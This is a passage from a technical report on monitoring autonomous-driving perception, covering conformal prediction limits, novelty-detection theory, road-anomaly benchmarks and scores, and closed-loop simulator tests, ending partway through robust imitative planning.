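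Missed alarms are correlated from one frame to the next. If the camera misses dark fabric in one frame, the fabric will probably be just as hard to detect a tenth of a second later. Adding a sensor that fails for different reasons, such as lidar, therefore helps more than adding frames from the same camera.

### A limit on missed alarms

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can keep the rate of missed alarms below a chosen limit, even without a guarantee that the underlying model is accurate. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies it to driver alerts.

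The developers collect calibration cases, which are recorded situations that became unsafe. The software gives each case a danger score using only data available before the situation became unsafe. With 99 cases, for example, the developers set the alert threshold at the fifth-lowest score. The car then gives an alert whenever a situation scores at or above that threshold.

A new unsafe case brings the total to 100. The method assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to have any rank from lowest score to highest. The car misses it only if it scores below the fifth-lowest of the old cases. At most four old cases can then score lower, so the new case must be among the five lowest of the 100. The chance of that is at most 5%.

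A threshold at the k-th lowest of n unsafe cases gives a miss rate of at most k/(n + 1). Luo and colleagues' bound, which allows for rounding, is 6% for the same numbers.

The proof does not depend on how good the score is, so the limit holds even with a bad score. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this with a robot that picks up objects. When they replaced its score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the system gave false alarms in 90 to 95% of the cases where the grasp would have worked.

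Having too few calibration cases has a similar effect. The paper proves that any method that uses only the order of the scores has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (1 + T)ε, where T is the number of unsafe cases and ε is the permitted miss rate. With nine unsafe cases and a permitted miss rate of 5%, such a method raises an alert in at least half of all safe situations.

The conformal method needs little data. It requires at least 19 unsafe cases to support a 5% limit on the miss rate without constant alerts, and Luo and colleagues found that about 30 worked well. Their formula for a conventional guarantee, ln(1/δ)/(2ε²), gives about 600 cases for a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence. This comparison somewhat overstates the conformal method's advantage, because a system with a threshold fixed in advance could also pass a conventional test by catching all of 59 unsafe cases.

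Conformal prediction needs less data partly because its guarantee is weaker. The 5% miss rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. With one particular set of 99 cases, the true miss rate could easily be 3% or 8%.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on recorded drives from two public datasets, nuScenes and Lyft. They used an existing model to predict where other road users would go, and counted a situation as unsafe if one of them came too close. With roughly 50 to 70 unsafe calibration cases, the miss rates stayed within the theoretical limit, and false alarms on nuScenes were well below 1%.

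That is a good result for single situations, but at ten checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean 360 false alarms an hour. The researchers also pooled the recordings and split them at random between calibration and testing, which made the two sets exchangeable. Their experiment confirms that the method works when its assumption holds, but it did not test how often the assumption holds on the road.

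### What the average hides

The guarantee applies to the overall miss rate across all unsafe cases. Suppose one unsafe case in twenty involves debris and the rest involve other vehicles. A monitor that caught every dangerous vehicle and missed all the debris would have an overall miss rate of 5%. Developers could calibrate the monitor separately for debris, but they would need enough examples of it.

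The guarantee also applies to each new case separately, so failures may still occur together, as they probably would in a fleet of cars running the same software. Luo and colleagues accept that the guarantee is therefore less reassuring to a company with a large fleet than to a single driver, who will rarely meet more than one such case.

A monitor can have a low miss rate and still give alerts too late. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor for pilots that had to give its alert 0.25 seconds before the aircraft passed a safety limit. When calibrated on 50 unsafe runs at a time, it kept its miss rate below the allowed maximum. But a car at 120 km/h travels only 8 metres in 0.25 seconds. Developers of a driving monitor would have to use the stopping distances above to decide when an alert is too late, and count late alerts as misses.

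### When the new case is unlike the old ones

The rank argument assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, and a new kind of obstacle probably isn't. If the 99 calibration cases are all cars, pedestrians and cyclists, a carpet need not be equally likely to take each of the 100 ranks. A detector that returns nothing for dark fabric will always score a dark carpet below all 99. It will then miss every dark carpet, even though the 5% figure was calculated correctly.

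Luo and colleagues call exchangeability a strong assumption, but they say developers can easily collect a new calibration set if conditions change, because the method needs only a few dozen unsafe examples. That works for a new city or season, but it can't help the first car that encounters the carpet.

A small shift in the distribution of cases weakens the guarantee only to a limited extent. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound on how much the guarantee can weaken when cases are not exchangeable. The bound uses the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a simple version, in which the miss rate rises by no more than the distance between the old and new distributions.

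If 2% of the unsafe cases a fleet meets are of kinds absent from the calibration set, the distance is at most 0.02 and the overall miss rate is at most about 7%. A manufacturer could reasonably report that figure for its fleet. But for the new kinds of obstacle alone, the distance is 1, and the car could miss every one without violating the bound.

Barber and colleagues also reduce the loss by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble current conditions, such as the most recent ones. This suits gradual change, like the drift in electricity demand they tested it on. It doesn't help with the carpet, because no calibration case is similar enough to justify extra weight.

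Two papers from 2026 make such bounds tighter or easier to use. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is often much smaller. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, derive a guarantee for new, unlabelled data if the shift has a known limit. In tests on small standard image sets, their method recovered some of the lost reliability by giving vaguer answers. Neither result solves the carpet problem. If the carpet's score always falls below every calibration score, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is also 1. The second guarantee needs a limit on the shift, and nobody can state in advance how far an unforeseen obstacle will shift the data.

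Even a moderate shift between calibration and test scenarios can matter in a driving simulator. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor around a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. The monitor received a camera image with the planned path drawn on it and predicted whether the car would collide within 2.5 seconds. They set a target of detecting 90% of unsafe frames, then tested the monitor on scenarios kept out of calibration.

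With the same alert threshold for every scene, the monitor caught 77.5% of unsafe frames with one model and 80.5% with another. But the test and calibration scenarios came from the same three families: hard braking, pedestrians on the road and a wall. An unfamiliar obstacle could differ much more from the calibration data.

Marques and colleagues then gave more weight to calibration cases whose representations in the model were similar to that of the current scene. This raised the figures to 89.6% and 88.4%, close to the target, but the monitor now gave false alarms on 51.8% and 44.5% of safe frames. It could prompt other software to examine the scene more closely, but it could not be used to alert a driver or trigger braking.

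A system can perform well in tests before release and much worse afterwards. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports on prediction tasks with data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The target was for 90% of the prediction sets to contain the right answer. On validation data the rate was between 84% and 99.9%, but after the shift it ranged from 12% to 100%, depending on the task. Standard tests detected a shift in every task but could not distinguish harmless shifts from those that caused severe failures. The study used tabular data rather than road scenes, but a car has the same problem if its monitor can detect only that something has changed.

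### Guarantees that adapt during driving

Adaptive conformal prediction avoids assumptions about the data by correcting itself as it goes. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use it to predict collisions of small and full-sized racing cars. After each prediction, the monitor updates its permitted error level:

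δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

Here δ is the long-run target, γ sets the size of the correction, and e_t is 1 if the last prediction range did not contain the true outcome and 0 otherwise. An error lowers δ_t, which widens the next range and makes the monitor more cautious.

Whatever the data, the average error rate over T predictions differs from the target by at most (max(δ_1, 1 − δ_1) + γ)/(γT). If the target and the starting level δ_1 are both 5% and γ = 0.01, this bound is 96/T. The average is therefore certain to be within one percentage point of the target after 9,600 predictions, which take 16 minutes at ten a second.

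The carpet may be in view for only three seconds, or 30 predictions. If all 30 are wrong, they add 0.3 percentage points to the error rate over those 16 minutes, so the monitor can meet its guarantee even if it is wrong the whole time the carpet is in view. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) addresses part of this problem by making larger corrections for more dangerous errors, though each correction still comes after the error.

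Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor has error-free knowledge of the map and the obstacles. This lets them study prediction separately from detection, but it leaves out detection errors, which are the most likely failure with the carpet. Their guarantee would be more useful for a visible obstacle that moves in an unfamiliar way, such as a tarpaulin in the wind.

### Whether software can learn to detect novelty

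Another approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs and stop trusting the controller when they occur. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends their 2022 paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examines when such detection is possible. The learner trains only on familiar data and must then sort new inputs into familiar and novel ones. The problem counts as learnable if, for every combination of familiar and novel data under consideration, the learner's expected error approaches that of the best available rule as the amount of training data grows.

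With no restriction on how novel objects may look, a driving system cannot always learn the best rule for detecting them from familiar examples alone. Suppose that some carpets look exactly like patches of fresh tarmac to a night camera. A rule that calls every dark patch familiar will miss the carpets, while one that calls every dark patch novel will raise false alarms on tarmac. The best compromise depends on how common such carpets are, which the system cannot learn from training data that contain no carpets.

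Fang and colleagues prove that a system often can't learn to tell familiar inputs from novel ones, even when the two never look the same. Learning fails if the available rules have limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension, in learning theory) and at least one of them can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. A boundary between familiar and novel inputs exists, but the training data come only from the familiar side.

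The positive results hold only under further conditions. For standard neural networks and non-overlapping data, learning is possible if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images meet the first condition in principle, since a camera has a fixed number of pixels and brightness levels. But there are so many possible images that this offers little practical reassurance.

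A more useful condition is a minimum distance between familiar and novel data. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) confirm in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a lack of overlap is not enough to guarantee learning, even if the amount of training data may vary from case to case. But if every novel input is further than a known distance τ from all familiar ones, the software can accept anything within τ of a training example and flag everything else. This procedure never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill in the familiar region. Learning is also possible without a minimum distance if the familiar and novel data do not overlap and at least one of them has a sufficiently smooth distribution.

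If familiar scenes varied independently in 20 respects, with ten distinguishable steps in each, there would be 10²⁰ combinations to cover with examples. Real scenes vary in much more orderly ways, which may help explain why practical detectors do better than the worst case suggests. Garov and Chaudhuri similarly suggest that real data and benchmarks may have properties that make detection easier.

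These theorems mean that no detector trained only on ordinary traffic can be guaranteed to recognise every kind of novelty. They do not show that a detector will miss a particular obstacle, such as a carpet, or that it will perform badly on most roads. A manufacturer that claims its system detects unfamiliar obstacles should therefore state how it expects those obstacles to differ from familiar scenes, and test that claim.

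The developer can also change the conditions of the problem by adding a sensor or training on examples of strange objects. A carpet and a patch of tarmac that look identical to a camera may differ in height by several centimetres, which a lidar might measure at close range. The theorems assume that the learner has no examples of strange objects. Fang and colleagues note that methods with access to such examples perform much better, but a new object on the road may not resemble them.

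Even a perfect novelty detector would not detect danger perfectly, because a system can perform well in unfamiliar conditions. Lin and colleagues trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings, the network kept the pole upright even though the cart's movements became very unlike those in training. A rule to stop at every sign of novelty would have raised false alarms in those cases.

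A detector can also make the opposite error and miss a case that needs an alert. Hodge and colleagues point out that a model can fail to learn something that its training data contained. If the recordings include a few carpets but the network never learned to brake for them, a detector that compares new images with the training data may find a close match and give no alert.

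## Tests on recorded data: does the software notice and understand what is strange?

Theorems about novelty detection describe the worst case. To measure how well a detector works in practice, researchers run it on recorded images in which people have marked the strange objects, and count what it finds. Most published tests use camera images. The best scores have risen a great deal since 2019, but each still comes from a few hundred images.

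### An anomaly score for every pixel

Most of this work builds on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns each pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or sky. Researchers usually train the network on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from European cities, with 19 classes. The network gives every class k a probability p_k at each pixel, and the simplest anomaly score is

s = 1 − max_k p_k

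A pixel that the network assigns to "road" with a probability of 0.99 has an anomaly score of 0.01. The software flags every pixel whose score exceeds a threshold.

This works only if the network is uncertain about things it has never encountered, and often it isn't. The softmax formula given earlier can assign a class a high probability just because the other classes match even worse. Suppose a pixel on the carpet has a raw score of 8 for road and 2 for each of the other 18 classes. Road then gets a probability of 96%, and the anomaly score is only 0.04. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tiger that a leading segmentation network of the time labelled as a person with high confidence.

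Researchers have tried several ways to detect unfamiliar objects. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) describes methods in which a generative network redraws the image. A network that can draw only familiar things may draw plain road where a carpet lies, and comparing the two images then reveals the carpet. Other methods measure how far the internal features of the driving system's network for an image lie from those for the training images. In outlier exposure, researchers paste objects from other photo collections into street scenes and train the network to be uncertain about them.

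Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, avoid extra training by using the shape of the road. Their software outlines the region that a segmentation network labels as road, then looks for holes inside the outline. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, compares the contents of each hole with descriptions of the 19 familiar classes. If none fits well, the software marks the hole as an anomaly. The method misses any obstacle that the network labels as road, such as the carpet in the example above, because this leaves no hole for CLIP to check.

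### Three sets of test images

*Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first dataset devoted to lost cargo. The team, mostly from the carmaker Daimler, recorded 112 stereo video sequences in 13 street settings, with 37 types of obstacle, including a pallet and a football. They outlined the objects in every tenth frame, which gave 2,104 labelled frames. Nine of the objects in the test set do not appear in the training set. The survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that the collection also includes toys, animals and some harmless objects.

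Pinggera and colleagues treated objects lower than 5 cm as harmless and left them out of their results. That makes sense for a thin piece of wood, but the unrolled part of the carpet would also fall below the limit, even if a loose carpet is dangerous to drive over.

Fishyscapes, the benchmark by Blum and colleagues, reuses some of these recordings. The researchers relabelled some frames and removed those where the hazard was a child or a bicycle, since Cityscapes already contains both. For another part, they pasted cows, sofas, aeroplanes and other objects into Cityscapes images. They kept most of the test images secret, because a developer who knows the objects can train a detector to find exactly those. They also planned a third part, to be updated every three months with new objects from the web.

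SegmentMeIfYouCan has two tracks. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 varied images from the web and defines an anomaly as anything that fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, wherever it appears in the scene. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images with 31 kinds of object, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, and defines an obstacle as any object on the road ahead, whether or not its class is familiar. Patches of road that merely look different count as road. This second definition is closer to what a car needs, since it treats the carpet as an obstacle and fresh tarmac as road.

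### What the scores count

Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to a strange object, and recall is the share of strange pixels that the software flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a pixel raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so it covers all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 100%. Random guessing scores about 0.3% in the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, because that is the share of its pixels that are strange.

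The other common measure is the false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95). The tester lowers the threshold until the software flags 95% of the strange pixels, then reports the share of ordinary pixels it also flags.

Even a low false-positive rate can mean many wrongly flagged pixels. In RoadObstacle21, an FPR95 of 0.07%, which is close to the best so far, means about 570 wrongly flagged pixels in an average image, which has about 2,500 pixels of real obstacle. A simple filter can remove the false pixels if they are scattered, but if they form clumps, the planner receives obstacles that don't exist.

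Both measures give large objects more weight. A cow near the camera can outweigh many distant bricks, so a detector can flag 95% of all strange pixels and still miss some obstacles entirely. Chan and colleagues therefore also count connected regions, which comes closer to measuring how many obstacles the software finds.

### Scores from 2019 to 2026

In the first Fishyscapes results, the simple score above reached an average precision (AP) of 1.8% on the Lost and Found images. The best method reached 34.3%, but when set to detect 95% of obstacle pixels, it also wrongly flagged 47% of ordinary pixels.

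One method that Blum and colleagues developed scored 79% on their web images of March 2019 but 42% on those of June, after they had improved the blending of the pasted objects. It scored only 4% on the real Lost and Found images. The objects had changed too, but the method probably owed part of its success on the pasted images to detecting the pasting.

In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) compare their detector with methods published since 2021, including UNO, MultiShiftSeg, PixOOD and OoDDINO. OoDDINO passes suspicious regions to a second, larger model for checking. The table shows AP first and FPR95 second, both in per cent. The first two rows come from Chan and colleagues' 2021 tests. The rest come from *LARAD*, except OoDDINO's Lost and Found figures, which come from *OoDDINO* (2025).

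| Method | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax (tested 2021) | 28.0 / 72.0 | 15.7 / 16.6 | 5.6 / 40.5 |
| Maximised entropy (tested 2021) | 85.5 / 15.0 | 85.1 / 0.8 | 44.3 / 37.7 |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 | 74.8 / 2.7 |
| MultiShiftSeg (2024) | 91.9 / 4.9 | 95.3 / 0.07 | Not listed |
| OoDDINO (2025) | 85.6 / 7.7 | 94.5 / 0.05 | 93.1 / 0.06 |
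| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 | 93.6 / 0.5 |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.07 | 77.8 / 11.6 |

No method is best on every dataset. PixOOD has the highest AP on Lost and Found but flags more than half of the ordinary pixels in RoadAnomaly21. LARAD has the highest AP on RoadAnomaly21 but does much worse on Lost and Found. Mu and colleagues explain that LARAD relies on the scene's layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. A carpet 150 metres away is such an obstacle, so the Lost and Found column matters more here.

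A method can score well on pixels and still miss many obstacles. In 2021 the maximised-entropy method had an FPR95 of only 0.8% on RoadObstacle21, but it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles, even under the most lenient rule for how much of an obstacle it had to cover. It also reported 151 false ones. Mu and colleagues give only pixel measures for LARAD, so we can't tell from its scores how many whole obstacles it misses.

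Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark cannot certify a system for use on the road and is far from covering every type of anomaly. RoadObstacle21 includes some night and snow scenes, but the researchers left another 85 images of night and extreme weather out of their experiments because the conditions differed so much from the training data. An unlit motorway is more like those 85 images than like a street in Cityscapes.

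### Detecting objects without naming them

An object detector draws boxes instead of labelling pixels, which takes less computation. The trouble is that an ordinary detector may draw no box at all round an object outside its list of classes. Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024), in *UNCOVER*, trained a detector to estimate how much of a box contains objects of any kind. The training target is

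t = |B ∩ (G₁ ∪ … ∪ Gₙ)| / |B|

where B is the predicted box, G₁ to Gₙ are the boxes that mark the real objects in the image, and the bars mean area in pixels. A box that lies half on a car and half on bare road has a target of 0.5. A box that straddles two adjacent cars matches neither of them well, but its target is close to 1. The network can therefore learn what objects have in common without having to locate each one exactly. During use, the software keeps a box with a low class score if its occupancy score is high enough, and reports an unknown object.

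The team also mixed photographs from two general image collections into the training data and added a class for objects outside normal traffic. The detector then found 78% of the objects in a labelled sample of RoadObstacle21 and 59% in the Lost and Found images. In Cityscapes it found only 16% of the objects that the researchers had held back as unknown, such as movable bins and bags, many of them small and partly hidden. It found 94% in RoadAnomaly21, but this is weak evidence because the sample appears to have contained only 16 objects. All the paper's percentages for that set are multiples of one-sixteenth.

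These figures are also generous because the test allowed the detector more candidates than a planner could brake for. For each image, the test kept the detector's 100 best candidates for unknown objects and counted an object as found if one of them fitted it well enough.

UNCOVER's main advantage is speed. It processed 26 images a second, while two segmentation methods, PEBAL and RPL, each processed about three. At 120 km/h, a car travels 1.3 metres between results with UNCOVER and 10 to 12 metres with the other two. But when UNCOVER and RPL had the same extra training images, UNCOVER found 50% of the objects in the Lost and Found dataset and RPL found 70%.

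Schmarje and colleagues then used depth to remove false alarms. A shadow or a road marking is flat, so the distance to the camera changes smoothly across it, while an upright object causes a break in that smooth change. Deleting nearby boxes without such a break cut the false-positive rate by 18% on average across several detectors. Recall also rose slightly, because fewer false boxes took up the 100 places. A carpet lying flat has much the same depth pattern as a road marking, so the filter could delete a correct detection of one.

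### Range, darkness and weather

A detection is useful only if it comes early enough. Pinggera and colleagues used two cameras side by side to find surfaces that stand up from the road, and detected objects 5 cm high at 20 metres with few false positives. A car travelling at about 49 km/h can stop within that distance if it brakes hard after a half-second delay. At 120 km/h it needs about 96 metres.

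The camera sets part of this limit. With the lenses in *Lost and Found*, an object 5 cm high fills about six rows of pixels at 20 metres and one and a half at 80 metres. Stereo depth estimates worsen even faster with distance. A one-pixel error in matching the two views shifts the estimated distance by about 0.8 metres at 20 metres and about 13 metres at 80 metres. *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) combined stereo geometry with a neural network that recognises small obstacles by their appearance, but a network cannot recover detail that the camera did not record.

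Lidar works in the dark, but its resolution is lower than a camera's, which matters most for flat objects. If a lidar is mounted 2 metres above the road with beams 0.1 degrees apart vertically, neighbouring beams are 14 cm apart at 80 metres, so they could pass above and below a roll of carpet 10 cm high. Because the beams meet the road at a shallow angle, they land almost 6 metres apart at 80 metres and about 20 metres apart at 150. The flat part of the carpet could lie entirely between two beams. Fog, heavy rain and snow make detection harder by scattering the laser pulses.

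Occupancy networks divide the space around the car into small cubes and predict which ones are full, whatever the contents. This suits an overturned lorry, which is large and solid but may match no familiar class, better than it suits a carpet. *Occ3D* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) provides occupancy labels for the nuScenes recordings, using cubes 40 cm wide and extending 40 metres from the car. A flat carpet fills only a thin layer of such a cube, and a car braking hard from 120 km/h needs about twice the labelled distance to stop.

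There is also less public evidence on lidar. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road datasets, analyses several camera datasets for anomaly segmentation but only one three-dimensional dataset, *Spotting the Unexpected*.

### Scoring the whole image

A monitor can also check whether the whole image resembles the training data. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* using vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images. The foundation model converts each Cityscapes training image into a list of numbers called its features. A second model, a normalising flow, then learns which features are common.

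The flow is a reversible function g that maps the training features onto a standard normal distribution. The density of a new image is

p(f) = N(g(f); 0, I) · |det J(f)|

where N is the normal density and J is the matrix of derivatives of g, which corrects for the way g stretches space. An image with a low density is unlike the training images. This needs no examples of strange objects and no access to the inside of the driving software.

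The researchers set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary Cityscapes images passed as familiar. The other 5% are false alarms, about 1,800 an hour at ten images a second. At this threshold, the best foundation model missed 16% of the Lost and Found images, wrongly passing them as familiar. A network of the same design trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, missed 44%, and the best of seven established methods missed 43%.

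At the settings used, the best model let through without an alert only 2% of night images, 4% of snow images and 8% of fog images, but 35% of rain images. An alert for every night image would be little use in a car designed to drive at night, so a developer would have to include night scenes in the training data and measure the carpet's effect separately.

The setting may also explain part of the Lost and Found result. Blum and colleagues point out that the street scenery is very different from that in Cityscapes, with many images from housing areas, industrial areas and large car parks, although Keser and colleagues describe the conditions as matching. A monitor could therefore score well by detecting unfamiliar scenery, such as a car park, rather than the obstacle. Another test avoids this problem by inserting artificial objects into Cityscapes images. Only 2% passed in that test, but the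 monitor might have been detecting traces of the editing. A cleaner experiment would be to photograph the same stretch of road with and without the carpet.

Keser and colleagues also checked whether unfamiliar images cause errors. They ran segmentation networks on street scenes from India, then kept only the quarter of the images most similar to Cityscapes. The accuracy of one network, measured by how well its regions overlapped with the correct ones, rose from 43.6% to 49.4%. Familiarity therefore does predict performance, but a gain of about six percentage points is small given that three-quarters of the images were rejected.

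### Familiar objects in strange places

A traffic cone that is ordinary beside the road becomes a hazard in the lane. Mu and colleagues argue that most anomaly detectors respond to unusual textures, because their training examples contain objects pasted in from other kinds of photograph. To train LARAD, they instead pasted ordinary background objects from Cityscapes onto the road. After removing implausible results by hand, they had more than 6,000 images in which the object's position was the main clue that it was an anomaly.

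This teaches a network to flag a cone in the lane, but not that a row of cones closes the ramp behind them, which depends on what people use cones for. Language models have learned a good deal of such knowledge from text. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) uses features from a model trained on images and text, and reports an AP on RoadAnomaly21 6.4 points higher than that of Mask2Anomaly, the method it builds on. But Mu and colleagues argue that models of this kind have no explicit way to represent where objects are in relation to one another.

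Elhafsi and colleagues, whose billboards and lorries appeared earlier, gave the language model a more direct role. An object detector first converted the camera image into a written list of the objects in the scene. A prompt asked the language model to assess whether anything on the list could cause the car to act dangerously. The model could use the fact that lorries transport traffic lights, even if no driving recording had shown one doing so. The researchers report that its judgements agreed with human reasoning in their driving and robot-arm experiments. However, the driving scenes came from a simulator, and the language model can't assess an object, such as the carpet, if the detector leaves it off the list.

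### Rare situations on real roads

COOOL, by AlShami, Kalita and colleagues (2024), tests whether software can recognise hazards in more than 200 real dashcam videos. For each video, the software must identify when the driver reacts, which object is the hazard and what that object is. The first task is scored against the driver's reaction, so software that detects a hazard earlier can lose marks. The third task requires more than a car needs, because a driver who brakes for "something dark in the lane" is right to do so even without knowing what it is.

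*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset that tests the driving decision instead. It contains 4,021 recorded segments, about 12 hours in all, of situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. The software receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a route instruction, and must output the car's path for the next five seconds.

Most earlier tests of this kind measured the distance between the predicted path and the recorded car's path. This measure penalises a model for passing a carpet on the left when the recorded driver passed it on the right. In *WOD-E2E*, people rated several possible paths for each situation out of 10, and a prediction scores well if it lies close to a path they rated highly.

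*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) describes the model that won Waymo's 2025 challenge, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The team trained it on 83 hours of ordinary driving and 11 hours of Waymo's rare situations, then refined it with fewer than 500 rated examples. It scored 7.99 on the test set. An earlier version scored 8.12 on the validation set, almost the same score as the path the recorded car took.

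That is an impressive result for so little driving data, but an average near 8 can include a few paths straight into the obstacle. A safety case would need the share of situations in which the predicted path was unacceptable, along with the reasons. The score also gives no credit for alerts, so a model that predicted a poor path but gave a correct warning would score no better than one that predicted the same path without a warning.

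### Driving models that state their reasons

Some driving models produce a written explanation along with the path. *Alpamayo-R1* (Nvidia, 2025) describes one that takes in camera video and the car's recent motion, generates a short text on what the car should do and why, and then generates a path. For the carpet, the text might read "slow down because there is an object in the lane". The training examples link each driving decision to its causes in the scene, using labels produced by a combination of software and human checking.

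On difficult recorded cases, the full model predicted paths up to 12% more accurately than a version without the written reasoning. In a test car, it took 99 milliseconds to produce an answer. A car at 120 km/h travels just over 3 metres in that time, so the reasoning may be fast enough for motorway driving.

The text and the path can disagree, as when a model writes that it will slow down for the carpet but produces a path at constant speed. Nvidia addressed this with reinforcement learning. Software converted each path into simple actions, such as braking or turning left, and rewarded the model if they matched the text. The company reports that this training improved the agreement between reasoning and action by 37%. This is a relative gain, so the two may still disagree in some cases.

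A stated reason can agree with the action without having caused it. The model could brake because the recorded driver's speed was already falling and write "object in the lane" because that is a common reason for braking. One way to check would be to edit the carpet out of the images and leave everything else unchanged. If the path stayed the same, the carpet was not the reason. Until developers routinely publish such tests, an engineer investigating a crash should treat the model's explanation only as a clue to what went wrong.

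### Whether broad training is enough

The recorded tests give some support to Tesla's argument that training on enough varied data leaves fewer obstacles unfamiliar. In the 2021 comparison by Chan and colleagues, the most accurate method on both tracks had used extra images of objects from outside street scenes. Schmarje and colleagues also tested Grounding DINO, a general detector that looks for whatever a text prompt names, using a list of possible objects from a language model. It found 74% of the Lost and Found objects and 31% of the hidden Cityscapes objects, compared with 59% and 16% for UNCOVER, but Grounding DINO was too slow for real-time use.

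A driving model with similarly broad training might handle the carpet well because it had been trained on thousands of photographs of living rooms. An alert would then be unnecessary, and a separate novelty detector could do harm by stopping the car for an object the model could have driven round.

But at 31%, more than two-thirds of those objects still go undetected, and broader training does not identify which ones. A Level 3 car must request help when it reaches its limits, so it needs some estimate of where they are. The developer can also use both approaches together. In Keser and colleagues' tests, broad training improved the novelty detector, cutting the share of missed Lost and Found images from 44% to 16%.

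Broad training is probably the better way to reduce the number of unfamiliar obstacles, but it is a weak reason to remove the alert, because the obstacles that remain unfamiliar are the ones the training didn't cover. It is harder to tell whether an alert that relies on the same features as the driving model can avoid repeating that model's mistakes.

### What a recording leaves out

In all the tests on recorded images, the software's decisions don't affect the next frame. If a model would have braked for the carpet at 150 metres, the next frame still comes from a car travelling at the original speed, so the model never gets the extra time or clearer view that slowing down would have given it.

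Tests on recorded data also miss how errors build up, because each new prediction starts from where the recorded car was, not from where the model would have taken it. Suppose a model steers 10 cm too far to the right every half second as it passes the carpet. The test would show ten small errors in five seconds, but on the road the car could end up a metre to the right and hit the carpet. On the way, its cameras would also record views that no careful driver ever produced.

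People in a recording cannot respond to what the model does. A model that stops suddenly in a motorway lane may look safe because the lorry behind keeps to the path it took when nobody stopped. If the model raises an alert, the recording cannot show whether a driver would look up, hesitate or grab the wheel. Testing what happens after the car starts braking requires a scene that responds to what the car does.

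## Simulator tests of controllers that judge their own uncertainty

A driving simulator provides such a scene. The controller's steering and braking change what its virtual sensors record next, so researchers can test whether an early sign of uncertainty leads to a better outcome. They call this a closed-loop test. Many of the tests below ran in CARLA, an open-source simulator of towns and traffic.

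### Several models score the same path

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) describes robust imitative planning (RIP), a method in which the controller uses disagreement among several models as a sign that a scene is unfamiliar.

Each model learns from recordings of an expert driver. Given the sensor data x, model k assigns a probability density to every path y the car might take over the next few seconds:

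q_k(y | x) = Π_t N(s_t; μ_k, Σ_k)

Here s_t is the car's position at step t, and N is a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the scene and the path so far. A high log q_k means that, under model k, an expert would probably take this path.

The models have the same design and learn from the same expert's driving. They differ in their random starting values and in which recordings a random draw gives them. On familiar roads, training pushes their scores close together. In an unfamiliar scene, the training data do little to fix the scores, so they tend to drift apart. The method measures this with the variance of the scores across models:

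u(y) = Var_k[log q_k(y | x)]

To choose a path, the controller takes each path's worst score from any model and picks the path whose worst score is highest:

y* = argmax_y { min_k log q_k(y | x) + log p(G | y) }

The last term favours paths that end near G, the next point on the route. A milder version uses the average score instead of the worst.

Suppose there are three models and two possible paths towards the carpet, both ending equally close to the route. The scores below are invented.

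| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 | −10 | 18 |
| Slow down | −5 | −4 | −6 | −5 | −6 | 0.7 |

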